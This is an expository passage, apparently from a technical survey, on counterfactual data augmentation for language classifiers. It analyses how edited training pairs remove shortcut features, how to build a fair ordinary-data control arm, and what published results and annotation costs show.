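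*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to clinical notes. Hospitals may send patients with a certain condition to particular caregivers, so a classifier can learn to recognise a caregiver's writing style instead of the condition. Feder and colleagues had a language model rewrite notes in the styles of other caregivers while keeping the diagnosis the same. If the rewrites are accurate and the training set is large enough, the classifier that performs best on the rewritten notes also has the smallest worst-case error across all possible links between caregivers and diagnoses.

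A team that knows the shortcut could also reweight its ordinary data. If 80 of 100 horror reviews are negative, counting each of the 20 positive ones four times removes the correlation without editing. But the result depends heavily on those 20 reviews. Feder and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, accurate copies need fewer examples than reweighting.

Label-flipping edits remove shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but they also suppress robust features that the editors overlook. Label-preserving edits keep all the robust features, along with every unnoticed shortcut.

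Both kinds depend on editors changing the right feature. In the two-feature model, if every label-flipping edit also reverses the shortcut, the weights return to (1/3, 1/3) and the edited copies are no better than ordinary data. If only one edit in five reverses the shortcut, its weight is about 0.05. The worst case is an edit that changes the label and reverses the shortcut but leaves the robust feature unchanged. If every copy has this error, the weights are (0, 1/2), and the classifier relies entirely on the shortcut.

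*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) examines this error in beer reviews, where an automatic editor might change what a review says about taste when the label concerns smell. An edit that turns the sentence about taste into nonsense does less damage than a fluent reversal, because the nonsense doesn't predict the new label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses a related problem in reward models, which score other models' answers. A language model writes the edits and may change irrelevant features by accident. To counteract this, the training data also includes pairs in which neither answer addresses the question, labeled as ties. The reward model then learns not to give an irrelevant answer credit for features such as bullet points.

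### A causal reading

In Joshi and He's model, the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the wording. Kaushik and colleagues also consider the reverse, in which the text determines the label, as when an annotator reads a text and labels it. In this reverse case, one feature affects the label directly and another does not, but a hidden common cause influences both features. For example, a small budget might make a film more likely to be a horror film and also less well made.

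Ordinary data is enough if the classifier measures the causal feature perfectly, because least squares then gives the non-causal feature no weight. Noise in that measurement makes the non-causal feature useful as indirect evidence about the causal one. With every coefficient and every other variance in Kaushik and colleagues' equations set to 1, the weights on the causal and non-causal features are (1, 0) without measurement noise and (0.6, 0.2) when the noise has a variance of 1. As the noise grows without limit, they approach (0, 0.5). Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of a review, learned from limited data, has a similar effect, even though the review itself isn't a noisy measurement.

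On this account, editing resembles an intervention on the causal feature. The seed and its copy have opposite values of that feature but the same background, so the background no longer predicts the feature. The model then gives the non-causal background no weight, even if the causal feature is measured with noise. Where the label causes the text, the editor instead simulates the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. This also removes the association between the background and the label.

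The two accounts differ on whether edits should remain useful as models improve. If measurement noise is the only problem, a network with better representations should rely less on the shortcut even without edits. But if the label causes the features, the shortcut remains useful evidence however well the network represents the text. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and acknowledge that text doesn't separate into variables as neatly as a linear model assumes. They tested their predictions by adding noise to different parts of the text.

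### Why an ordinary loss does not see pairs

Least squares adds up one squared error for each example:

loss = Σ (*y*ᵢ − *w* · *x*ᵢ)²

Each term in the loss contains a single example, and nothing in the formula shows which two examples form a pair. Shuffling the training set leaves the best weights unchanged. Cross-entropy is also a sum over single examples. Teney and colleagues object that ordinary training therefore discards valuable information about how the two examples in a pair are related.

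In the large-sample limit, then, only the overall mix of features and labels matters. A broken-pair arm has the same mix as the paired arm if its seeds and copies come from the same sources in the same proportions. Such an arm reproduces the averages in the first table of this section, so its weights also approach (1/2, 0) and the pairing effect is zero. The edits still weaken the shortcut, but they don't need to be in complete pairs to do it.

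With less data, pairing can help by balancing the backgrounds exactly. If the edit turns the robust feature into its exact opposite, as Fan and colleagues assume, every background feature occurs equally often with both labels and with opposite values of the robust feature. The classifier therefore gives these background features no weight. In a broken-pair arm, the backgrounds balance only on average, so the classifier picks up some chance correlations.

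Suppose the data has one robust feature of strength 1 and 100 background features unrelated to the label. With 1,000 training examples, the paired arm would reach 84% accuracy and the broken-pair arm about 82%. With 10,000 examples, the gap would shrink to about 0.2 percentage points.

Even this advantage depends on the kind of edit. Joshi and He's edit moves the robust feature by a fixed amount, so the seed's random noise carries over to the copy. Background features can still match that noise by chance, and in this example the paired arm would be no better than the broken-pair arm.

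A team can also build the pairing into the loss by adding a term that compares the members of a pair, as Teney et al. and Qiu et al. did. The linear model predicts that, without such a term, any pairing effect will shrink as the training set grows, but the edit effect will not.

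## The ordinary-data control arm

In the linear model, training on edited copies works better than training on an equal number of ordinary examples where a shortcut fails, and worse where the shortcut still works. Testing this on real text requires a control arm trained with an equal number of extra ordinary examples. Results so far depend on the task, the test and how carefully researchers chose the control examples.

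### Building the arm

Suppose a team has 1,700 film reviews and one edited copy of each, for a total of 3,400 examples. The simplest control keeps the 1,700 originals and adds 1,700 other unedited reviews. The additions should come from the same source as the originals and pass the same filters. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, removed the longest 20% of IMDb reviews before choosing which to edit, to keep the editing manageable. A control drawn from the whole collection would contain longer reviews than the paired arm, and some of the difference in scores might come from length.

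Keeping the seeds in the control makes the comparison more precise, because the arms then share half of their data. It isn't essential, and Huang and colleagues drew fresh sets instead.

The control arm's labels match the paired arm's if each added review has the same label as the edited copy it replaces. With 1,020 positive and 680 negative seeds, the edited copies are 680 positive and 1,020 negative. Adding ordinary reviews in those numbers gives the control the same even split as the paired arm.

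Both arms also need the same search over learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. The validation set, which researchers use to decide when to stop training, is easier to overlook. Huang and colleagues used each dataset's own validation set, so the stopping point depended partly on edited text in the paired arm but only on ordinary text in the control. A common validation set would remove this difference, although researchers would still have to decide how much edited text it should contain.

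The control set is a random draw, so the team should draw several and train on each more than once. This measures variation only in the control arm, since most teams can produce only one set of edits. Training on random subsets of the pairs gives some idea of the variation in the counterfactual arm.

### How the workers made the edits

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, limiting the work to US residents with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%. They sampled 2,500 reviews, half of them positive, and had two workers revise each review. Over four weeks, they inspected every revision by hand and rejected about 2%. They picked one accepted revision per review at random, which left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

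The workers reversed opinions in many ways. Some replaced adjectives or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic, or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic. Two workers editing the same review often changed different parts of it. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. This variety probably helps, as varied edits did in the linear model.

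For NLI, workers edited each sentence pair towards each of the other two labels, once by changing only the hypothesis and once by changing only the premise. Three other workers then judged whether each new label was correct, and the researchers settled disagreements. The researchers kept only the seeds that had valid edits of both kinds for both labels, which removed about 9% of the data.

### Results on film reviews

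Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on all three of the sets needed to separate the volume effect from the edit effect:

| Arm | Training reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews | Accuracy on original reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | 1,700 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Ordinary-data | 3,400 | 86.1 | 90.2 |
| Paired | 3,400 | 95.1 | 88.5 |

On the edited reviews, the raw gain is 12.9 points, of which 3.9 are the volume effect and 9.0 the edit effect. Without the control, a team would have credited the edits with all 12.9 points. On the original reviews, the raw gain is 1.1 points, with a volume effect of 2.8 and an edit effect of −1.7, so adding the edits helped less than adding ordinary reviews would have.

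The evidence is stronger for the 9.0-point edit effect than for the 1.7-point effect. With 488 test reviews, 9.0 points is a difference of 44 reviews. Even if the two models never failed on the same review, McNemar's statistic would be 21, far larger than chance would likely produce. The 1.7-point effect is a difference of only 8 reviews, which would reach the conventional significance threshold only if the models disagreed on 16 reviews or fewer. Both calculations compare single trained models because the published table has one score per arm.

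The same study included four other classifiers and three out-of-distribution test sets: Amazon reviews of products such as appliances and software, Twitter posts, and Yelp reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes work from word frequencies. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network trained from scratch, and the ELMo model is a similar network that starts with pretrained word representations. The next table gives the edit effect for each, in points.

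| Model | Edited IMDb | Original IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 33.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 43.0 | 3.7 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| Bi-LSTM | 32.4 | 1.1 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 8.2 |
| ELMo | 30.9 | 2.6 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| BERT | 9.0 | −1.7 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

BERT's paired arm beat the control on Amazon (85.1% to 80.0%), Twitter (82.9% to 79.3%) and Yelp (89.4% to 85.3%). The control did better in only one of the 15 out-of-distribution comparisons, ELMo on Amazon, and by less than a point. These results are the study's best evidence that the edits did more than prepare the models for edited text, because nobody had edited the test texts. These three tests have no seed-only arm, so they show the effect of the edits but not of the extra data.

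Three of the five models were more accurate on the original reviews when trained with the edits than with the same amount of ordinary data, so the loss of accuracy for BERT and the SVM may be partly due to chance.

BERT's edit effect on the edited reviews is much smaller than the others' because its control already classified those reviews well. The other four controls scored between 48% and 61%. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was pretrained on more text, in which the shortcuts may not have held. If that is right, better pretrained models should gain less from edits, though one pretrained classifier is weak evidence for a trend.

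Another control used far more data. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews scored 88.3% on the edited ones, 6.8 points below the paired arm, which used only 3,400 reviews. Adding the 1,700 edited reviews to the 19,000 raised this to 93.9% and left accuracy on the original reviews at 93.2%. The simpler models gained much less from this mixture than from the small paired set. The SVM reached 76.2% with the mixture and 87.3% with the paired set, and naive Bayes reached 48.4% and 91.2%. This is what the cancellation argument implies, since fewer than one in ten of the original reviews has an edited copy to offset its shortcuts.

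### Results on sentence pairs

The NLI experiment has the same three arms and also uses BERT. The last two columns split the edited test pairs by which sentence the workers changed.

| Arm | Training pairs | Original | All edited | Edited premise | Edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | 1,670 | 72.2 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary-data | 8,300 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Paired | 8,300 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

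On the edited pairs, the raw gain of 17.5 points consists of a volume effect of 5.8 and an edit effect of 11.7. On the original pairs, the raw gain is only 1.3, because an edit effect of −4.3 offsets most of the volume effect of 5.6. The team would have scored more than 4 points higher on ordinary SNLI by adding ordinary examples instead of edits, but comparing the paired arm only with the seeds would suggest that the edits helped slightly.

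The edit effect is 20.0 points on edited premises but only 3.5 on edited hypotheses. When workers change only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so a model that judges mainly by the hypothesis cannot do well. The paired arm trained on such cases, while ordinary SNLI rarely penalizes relying on the hypothesis. BERT trained on about 500,000 original pairs scored 74.3% on edited hypotheses, 4.7 points above the paired arm, but only 54.3% on edited premises, 10.3 points below it.

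### Why the verdict depends on the test

The paired arm has an advantage on edited test sets beyond any better grasp of the task, because its training data contains the same types of edit, made under the same instructions by workers from the same pool. BERT trained on only the 1,700 edited film reviews scored 90.8% on the edited test set, 4.7 points above the ordinary-data arm, despite having half as many examples and no pairs. The same model scored only 80.4% on the original reviews, so familiarity with the type of review affects scores on that test set too.

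The control has an advantage on original test sets, because the shortcuts in its training data still work there. In the linear model with one robust feature and one shortcut, dropping the shortcut lowered the score on such a test by 8 points.

Which arm scores higher overall can therefore depend on how much edited text the test contains. With BERT's film-review scores, the paired arm is ahead once edited reviews exceed about 16% of the test. For the sentence pairs, the threshold is about 27%. Neither mixture is more correct, so both scores need reporting.

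Pair consistency would combine the two kinds of text more meaningfully, but the published accuracies aren't enough to calculate it exactly. They imply a range of 83.6% to 88.5% for BERT's paired arm on film reviews and 76.3% to 86.1% for the control. The paired arm is very likely more consistent, but the ranges overlap.

An out-of-distribution test avoids the familiarity problem because neither arm has trained on data from its source. But the test still isn't neutral if it contains the same shortcuts as the training data.

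### No edit effect on MNLI

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, instead of BERT, on the 8,300 seed and edited examples from the NLI study, and compared the results with training on five separate draws of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples and on the 1,700 seed examples alone. Each round of training had 20 runs, with the learning rate, batch size and random seed chosen at random, so a lucky setting was much less likely to decide the result than in a comparison of single runs. The main test was the MNLI validation set of about 20,000 sentence pairs.

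The paired arm had a higher median accuracy than the seed-only arm, but no higher than the ordinary-data arm. There was therefore a raw gain and a volume effect, but no positive edit effect. Khashabi and colleagues had found much the same with BoolQ, where a half-edited training set did no better than an ordinary one of equal size.

Huang and colleagues also used two collections of diagnostic examples. One targets specific weaknesses, such as antonyms, numbers and spelling errors, and the other covers broader abilities, including logic and background knowledge. The paired and ordinary-data arms did about equally well in most categories, but on negation the paired arm did worse than both the ordinary-data arm and training on the seeds alone. The negation examples add the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces the word "not" without changing the correct answer.

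Since the paired set includes the seeds, the 6,600 edited examples must have made the model worse at this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing association between negation words and contradiction. This is plausible because adding "not" is one of the easiest ways to make a hypothesis false. The linear model also allows for an edit that introduces a new feature predicting the new label, as would happen here.

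Edits helped with reviews from other sources but not with MNLI, possibly because they cover less of what matters in MNLI. Editors can probably change most of what matters in a review, as Fan and colleagues argue, but the relation between two sentences can depend on almost anything in them.

The NLI control also had a bigger advantage in variety than the film-review control. The paired NLI arm had four edits for every seed, so its 8,300 examples covered about 1,700 original situations, while the control covered up to 8,300, a ratio of up to about five to one. For film reviews, the ratio was two to one.

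MNLI may also be a poor test of the benefit. Crowd workers wrote its hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's. If they fell into the same habits, SNLI's shortcuts would still work on MNLI, and edits that weakened those shortcuts would not improve accuracy there. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that the edits' large effect on edited sentence pairs did not carry over to new genres.

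### Shrinking the paired set

Teams with no more ordinary data to add can instead shrink the paired set to the size of the seed set and compare the two. Wang and Culotta (2020) did this in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, using logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the same film reviews and human edits.

| Training data | Reviews | Original test | Edited test |
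|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 1,700 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Seeds and edits, shrunk | 1,700 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| Seeds and edits, all | 3,400 | 81.8 | 86.9 |

The raw gain on the edited test is 25.4 points. Of this, 23.3 points remain when the number of examples is held at 1,700, and doubling the set adds the other 2.1. The 23.3 points are the effect of editing, but measured with half as many examples as a control with added ordinary data would use. The 2.1 points are the effect of volume, but measured with edited data instead of ordinary data. Both figures may therefore differ from those obtained by adding ordinary examples to the control. Adding ordinary examples is the better guide for a team that will train on the full set, while shrinking the set is the better guide for a team with a fixed budget that must choose between new examples and edits.

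Shrinking a paired dataset by dropping individual examples at random breaks up many of the pairs. If a program keeps half of the examples this way, both members survive in only about a quarter of the pairs, and half of the remaining examples have lost their partner. The result is a mixture of a paired arm and a broken-pair arm. Keeping or dropping whole pairs avoids this.

Wang and Culotta focused mainly on edits made without human editors. Their program found influential words by looking for pairs of sentences from opposite classes that were nearly identical except for one word. It then replaced those words with antonyms and reversed the label, for example changing "boring" to "interesting" in a sentence about a free book. The size-matched comparison is less favorable with these automatic edits. Accuracy on the edited film reviews rose from 61.5% to 71.3%, but accuracy on the original reviews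 fell from 81.6% to 64.8%. Accuracy on the original reviews was 74.2% before the training set was shrunk to match sizes.

When Wang and Culotta controlled for size, five of their scores fell by 7 to 9 points, although they describe the changes as minor, within 4 points. The human edits held up well at the smaller size, but many of the automatic ones did not. A comparison at full size would have partly hidden this difference.

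### A control from a different source

The added examples in the control arm need to match the counterfactual ones in source as well as number. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tested a method in which a search system finds sentences with the opposite label and GPT-3 uses words from them to edit a training example. They added 1,700 of these edited examples to the full IMDb training set and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. As a baseline, they added 1,700 film reviews from Amazon instead.

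| Added to IMDb | IMDb | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.0 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| Amazon reviews | 91.2 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| CORE edits | 91.2 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 |
| Human edits | 91.3 | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 |

On SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews, adding the CORE edits gave accuracy 17.7 points higher than adding the Amazon reviews. Compared with adding nothing, the edits raised accuracy by 6.2 points, but most of the gap came from the Amazon reviews, which lowered it by 11.5. Increasing a training set by 7% with more of the same material should hardly change the score, so the Amazon reviews must have differed from the IMDb ones in some harmful way. A control drawn from IMDb would probably have scored close to the model with no additions, which would put the effect of the edits nearer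 to 6 points than to 18.

On the contrast sets, where the Amazon reviews did no harm, the edit effect is 2.5 points for CORE and 4.5 for the human edits. Dixit and colleagues checked 100 CORE edits for each task and found that about 40% had the wrong label, so it is surprising that the data helped at all. They attribute the benefit to the variety of the edits, which would fit the linear model's penalty for repeating one type of edit.

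Their NLI baseline has the opposite problem from the Amazon reviews, which can exaggerate an advantage over ordinary data. The baseline consists of examples from WaNLI, which builds on the MNLI examples that models found most ambiguous. It is therefore probably a harder standard than ordinary data, and a tie with it could hide an advantage over ordinary examples. Against this baseline, the CORE edits gained 1.7 points on HANS, a test of misleading word overlap, and lost half a point on SNLI.

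### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In recent work, language models usually write the edits, which makes it practical to double a training set. Several of these studies nevertheless omit the ordinary-data arm. For example, *Truth or Twist?* (2025), which is mainly about how to judge whether an edit has flipped a label, compares BERT trained on 500 examples and their edited copies with BERT trained on the 500 examples alone. *Macro* (2026) compares edits from three sources with the original training data. Its own edits, written by Gemma3-12B, improved accuracy on two topic-classification datasets, while those from a simpler prompting method lowered it. This shows that some edits make better training data than others, but not that any of them beat additional ordinary text.

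Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, used three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to write edits in six languages, and trained a multilingual BERT with and without them. Training on original and edited examples in all six languages raised accuracy on English NLI from 72.2% to between 73.5% and 74.6%, depending on which model wrote the edits. Doubling the data with ordinary examples might have raised accuracy as much.

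The losses in that study are more informative than the gains. Accuracy on Swahili NLI fell from 59.0% to between 55.2% and 57.7%. Adding ordinary Swahili examples from the same source would be unlikely to lower the score, so the effect of the edits was probably even more negative than the raw loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results on both tasks to flawed edits, some of which repeated the original text or were in the wrong language. In topic classification, the other task, they found that edits often failed to change the true label, which left wrong labels in the training data.

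Two studies of distillation match the amount of data in both arms. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, trained small student models from the DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5 families to imitate a larger teacher. The control arm had *k* ordinary examples, and the paired arm had *k*/2 ordinary examples with an edited copy of each. Each edit was a small change that flipped the teacher's answer, but not always the correct answer. Across six datasets, with *k* between 8 and 512, the paired arm generally did better, especially at 64 examples or fewer. In one comparison on IMDb, students trained on four reviews and their edits scored more than 10 points higher than students trained on eight ordinary reviews. With so few examples, the result depends heavily on which reviews the team draws.

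Hamman and colleagues offer an explanation other than the removal of shortcuts. In logistic regression, the information an example provides about the weights is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for one of the classes. This is 0.25 when the teacher is undecided and about 0.05 when it is 95% sure. An edit that only just flips the answer lies close to the undecided point, so it can provide as much information as about five typical examples, other things being equal. If they are right, ordinary data contains the same information but less of it per example, so the control should catch up as the training set grows, whereas an edit effect from cancelling a shortcut would persist. The larger gains at small *k* fit the prediction that the control catches up.

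*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) extended the approach to answering questions about a passage. GPT-4o-mini replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same kind, such as a different person or date, and a filter kept the edit only if the teacher's answer changed accordingly. Students from the T5 and Qwen2.5 families did better with these pairs than with unedited examples alone. On TriviaQA, the T5 students gave the exact answer 8.8 percentage points more often when trained on 32 pairs. The benchmarks contain ordinary questions, so familiarity with edited text can't explain the gain.

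Kehelella and Dutta describe the training budgets as equal. Because 32 pairs make 64 examples, the 8.8-point gain can be attributed to the edits only if the control also had 64 examples. The choice of ordinary examples also matters. In the same experiments, they found that questions on which the teacher was nearly undecided made poor training data without their edited copies, so a control made up of these questions would be easier to beat than one drawn at random.

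## What counts as the same amount of data

A control arm with "the same amount of data" as a paired arm could have the same number of examples, tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads), training updates or distinct seeds, or it could cost the same to produce. A team cannot match all of these at once, because an edited copy repeats most of its seed and may cost more or less to produce than a new example.

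### One paired set, four possible controls

The NLI set that Kaushik and colleagues collected has about 8,300 examples, built from 1,700 seeds. The table compares it with four sets of ordinary SNLI examples that each match it in some way. The update counts are for an assumed 20 passes in batches of 32, and the size of the cost-matched control is based on the assumption that an edit costs a third as much as a new example.

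| Training set | Examples | Unedited examples | Updates | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired set | 8,300 | 1,700 | 5,190 | 42,500 |
| Control matched on examples | 8,300 | 8,300 | 5,190 | 60,200 |
| Control matched on distinct seeds | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,060 | 21,500 |
| Control matched on four-word sequences | about 4,900 | about 4,900 | 3,060 | 42,500 |
| Control matched on cost | 3,900 | 3,900 | 2,440 | about 37,000 |

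The exact sequence counts come from Huang and colleagues. The approximate figures are based on the assumption that the number of sequences grows as a fixed power of the number of examples. The control matched on distinct seeds is the seed-only arm, so comparing it with the paired arm gives the raw gain again.

The seed-only arm gets a fifth as many updates as the paired arm, so it may be undertrained. Matching the updates would take 98 passes over the seeds, and the model may memorise the examples. Cutting the paired arm to four passes avoids that but might leave the paired arm undertrained.

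These update counts are upper limits. Huang and colleagues used early stopping, which ends a run once its validation score stops improving. Some of their runs also used batches of 64, which halves the number of updates. So undertraining is a concern only for runs that were still improving when they reached the limit. A team can check for this by plotting each arm's validation score against the number of updates.

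Equal numbers of examples can also contain very different numbers of tokens. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) collected 8,500 NLI examples with each of five procedures. In the standard procedure, as with SNLI, annotators write three hypotheses for each sentence. Another procedure replaces the sentence with a whole paragraph. The average lengths imply about 290,000 tokens for the standard set and 680,000 for the paragraph set, 2.4 times as many. Annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per prompt with both, so the two sets required roughly the same labour.

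### How much new text an edit adds

The 6,600 edits in the NLI set added 21,000 four-word sequences that were not in the seeds. If the seeds are typical of SNLI, 6,600 more ordinary examples would have added 38,700. By this measure, an edit contributes a little over half as much new text as an ordinary example. For single words the proportion is just under half, since the edits added 1,300 new words and ordinary examples would have added 2,700.

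Some of the repetition in counterfactual pairs cancels the shortcuts, so a comparison at equal numbers of examples reflects both that benefit and the loss of variety.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the paired arm beat the seeds alone on MNLI because its data was more varied. If so, the ordinary control should have scored higher than the paired arm, since it had 42% more four-word sequences. It did not, so either the additional variety no longer helped, or the edits had some other benefit that made up for their lower variety.

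### Spending a fixed budget

An annotation team usually has a budget, not a target number of examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *Natural Perturbation for Robust Question Answering*, another version of their BoolQ paper, therefore compare training sets of equal cost. They set the cost of a new question at 1 and the cost of an edit at *r*. A cluster consists of a seed and its edits. If it has *c* questions, the seed costs 1 and the *c* − 1 edits cost *r* each, so *C* clusters cost:

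*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

With a budget of 1,500, a team could buy 1,500 new questions. Clusters of four would give it these numbers instead:

| Cost of an edit (*r*) | Cost of a cluster | Clusters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | 2,140 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 750 | 3,000 |

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on such sets and tested it on the BoolQ contrast sets, the original BoolQ test and 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, a different reading dataset. They first kept the total at about 3,700 questions and raised the cluster size from one to four, which reduced the number of clusters from 3,700 to 951. They report that cluster size did not affect the model's quality. When they instead fixed the number of clusters at 1,000 and treated edits as free, larger clusters consistently helped. This second result is a raw gain, because the training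 set also grew from 1,000 to 4,000 questions.

With the budget fixed at 1,500, clusters of four gave better results when *r* was 0.6 or less. At a ratio of one third, Khashabi and colleagues estimate an advantage of about 10% on the contrast sets and 5% on MultiRC, but the clustered set then has twice as many questions as the control. If edits and new questions are about equally useful one for one, as the comparison at 3,700 suggests, the advantage comes mainly from the larger number of questions. A comparison at equal cost includes this volume effect on purpose, so it can help a team decide what to buy, but it cannot show that edits teach a model something that ordinary examples do not.

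Cheaper examples can also be less useful. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compares several ways of collecting NLI data with the same annotation budget. The cheaper methods produced about twice as many examples, but models trained on them did no better.

Another comparison uses the complete BoolQ training sets, which are nearly the same size. The ordinary set has 9,427 questions and the edited set has 9,727, but the edited set has only 2,408 clusters. The table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on each set and on both together.

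| Training set | Contrast sets | MultiRC | Edited BoolQ | Original BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 71.1 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 86.1 |
| Seeds and edits | 69.3 | 76.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| Both | 76.4 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 85.5 |

At this size, the choice does seem to matter. Training on edits lowered accuracy on original questions by 7.5 points and raised it on MultiRC by 6.2, though the MultiRC difference is only 16 questions. Accuracy on the contrast sets fell by 1.8 points, or about 6 questions, which could easily be chance. Still, it is surprising that a model trained on thousands of edited questions did no better there. Experts edited the contrast sets, and their changes may have differed from the crowd workers' changes.

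### Seeds or edits in the single-question clusters?

How to interpret the result at 3,700 questions depends on which question is kept when a cluster is reduced to one. If it is always the seed, the single-question set is an ordinary-data arm, and the result shows an edit effect of about zero. If a program picks any member of the cluster, most of the questions are edits without their seeds, because the median cluster has three questions. The comparison would then measure the effect of keeping clusters together more than the effect of editing.

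Khashabi and colleagues describe these sets as having no perturbations and count each question at full cost, which suggests that they used seeds. But their sampling rule takes up to *c* questions from each cluster and does not require the seed to be one of them.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile with a seeds-only set. The training portion has only 2,408 clusters, so 3,700 single-question clusters would need seeds from the validation or test portions. The researchers kept 45% of the answers at "no", which would take about 1,665 "no" seeds. If the seeds had BoolQ's usual 62% share of "yes", all 4,064 clusters in the dataset would supply only about 1,540 "no" seeds. This evidence is circumstantial, since the seeds may have had a different balance of answers. Neither shortage affects the comparison with a budget of 1,500, which needs far fewer seeds.

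### What an edit costs

The case for edits on a fixed budget depends on *r*, and published figures vary widely. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edit. They didn't know what BoolQ's questions had cost, so they assumed $0.60 for writing a new one, which gives a ratio of one third.

A new question can cost much more than that. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) describes a project that aimed to pay at least $15 an hour and spent $1.75 on each new multiple-choice question. Dividing $0.20 by $1.75 gives a ratio of 0.11, but much of the difference in cost could come from wages. The ratio is meaningful only if the same people, or people on the same pay, do both jobs. Fixed costs also affect it. Giving writers expert feedback raised the cost to $3.76 per question if the researchers discarded the practice rounds, but after training, each further question cost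 $1.75 again.

In pilot tests by Kaushik and colleagues, workers took about five minutes to edit a film review and four to edit an NLI sentence. At $15 an hour, those edits would cost $1.25 and $1.00, but the researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification. The whole study cost $10,778 and produced 2,440 edited reviews and 9,064 edited sentence pairs, so each usable edit cost about $0.94, including checks and rejected work.

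Bowman and colleagues used one pool of 19 professional annotators to compare writing sentences from scratch with editing existing ones. In two of their procedures, the three text boxes already contained a sentence to edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from elsewhere. Annotators still took 3 to 4 minutes per prompt, about as long as with empty boxes, although the researchers had expected the existing text to save time.

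Joshi and He cite this finding as evidence that edits cost about as much as new examples, and Huang and colleagues use it to argue that crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data. However, the annotators were writing hypotheses with some starting text, which they could delete, rather than editing finished examples to flip their labels. The finding shows that starting text doesn't necessarily save time, but it doesn't show how long it takes to turn an entailment into a contradiction with as few changes as possible.

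Editing may well be slower than writing. Annotators who write three hypotheses in 3 to 4 minutes spend 60 to 80 seconds on each, while one of Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits takes four minutes. The table shows how much the ratio depends on which figures a team combines.

| Cost of an edit | Cost of a new example | Ratio (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 (Khashabi and colleagues) | $0.60 (their assumption) | 0.33 |
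| $1.00–1.25 (Kaushik and colleagues' times at $15 an hour) | $1.75 (*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*) | 0.57–0.71 |
| 3–4 minutes for three hypotheses, boxes filled (Bowman and colleagues) | 3–4 minutes for three hypotheses, boxes empty (Bowman and colleagues) | about 1 |
| 4 minutes per NLI edit (Kaushik and colleagues) | 1–1.3 minutes per hypothesis (Bowman and colleagues) | 3–4 |

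Only the ratio of about 1 comes from the same people doing both jobs. The others combine different workers, tasks or pay, so they are rough guides at best.

Verification moves the cost ratio closer to 1, because new examples need checking too. Adding three checks at $0.15 each to both of Khashabi and colleagues' figures would bring the cost of an edit to $0.65 and that of a new question to $1.05. The ratio would rise from 0.33 to 0.62, slightly above the level at which they found edits worthwhile.

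All of these figures apply only when someone has to write the ordinary example. A team using SNLI or IMDb already has far more ordinary examples than edits, so adding another costs nothing. The budget argument for edits is therefore strongest for new tasks and weakest for the well-known datasets that researchers have mostly used to test edits.

### Edits written by language models

A language model can write both edits and new examples without crowd workers. An edit may use more tokens than a new example of the same length, because the model has to read the seed and reproduce most of it. A fair control for model-written edits would include new examples from the same model, with the same spending on generation and checking.

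Checking the edits can make up most of their cost. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 Large to rewrite sentences from film reviews to express the opposite opinion. In a random sample of 50 edits from one version of the method, only about half had changed sentiment. If three people checked each edit at $0.15 per check and half passed, each usable edit would cost $0.90 even if generation were free. That is close to the $0.94 that Kaushik and colleagues spent on a human edit. More reliable models would lower this cost because fewer edits would fail, but every edit would still need checking.

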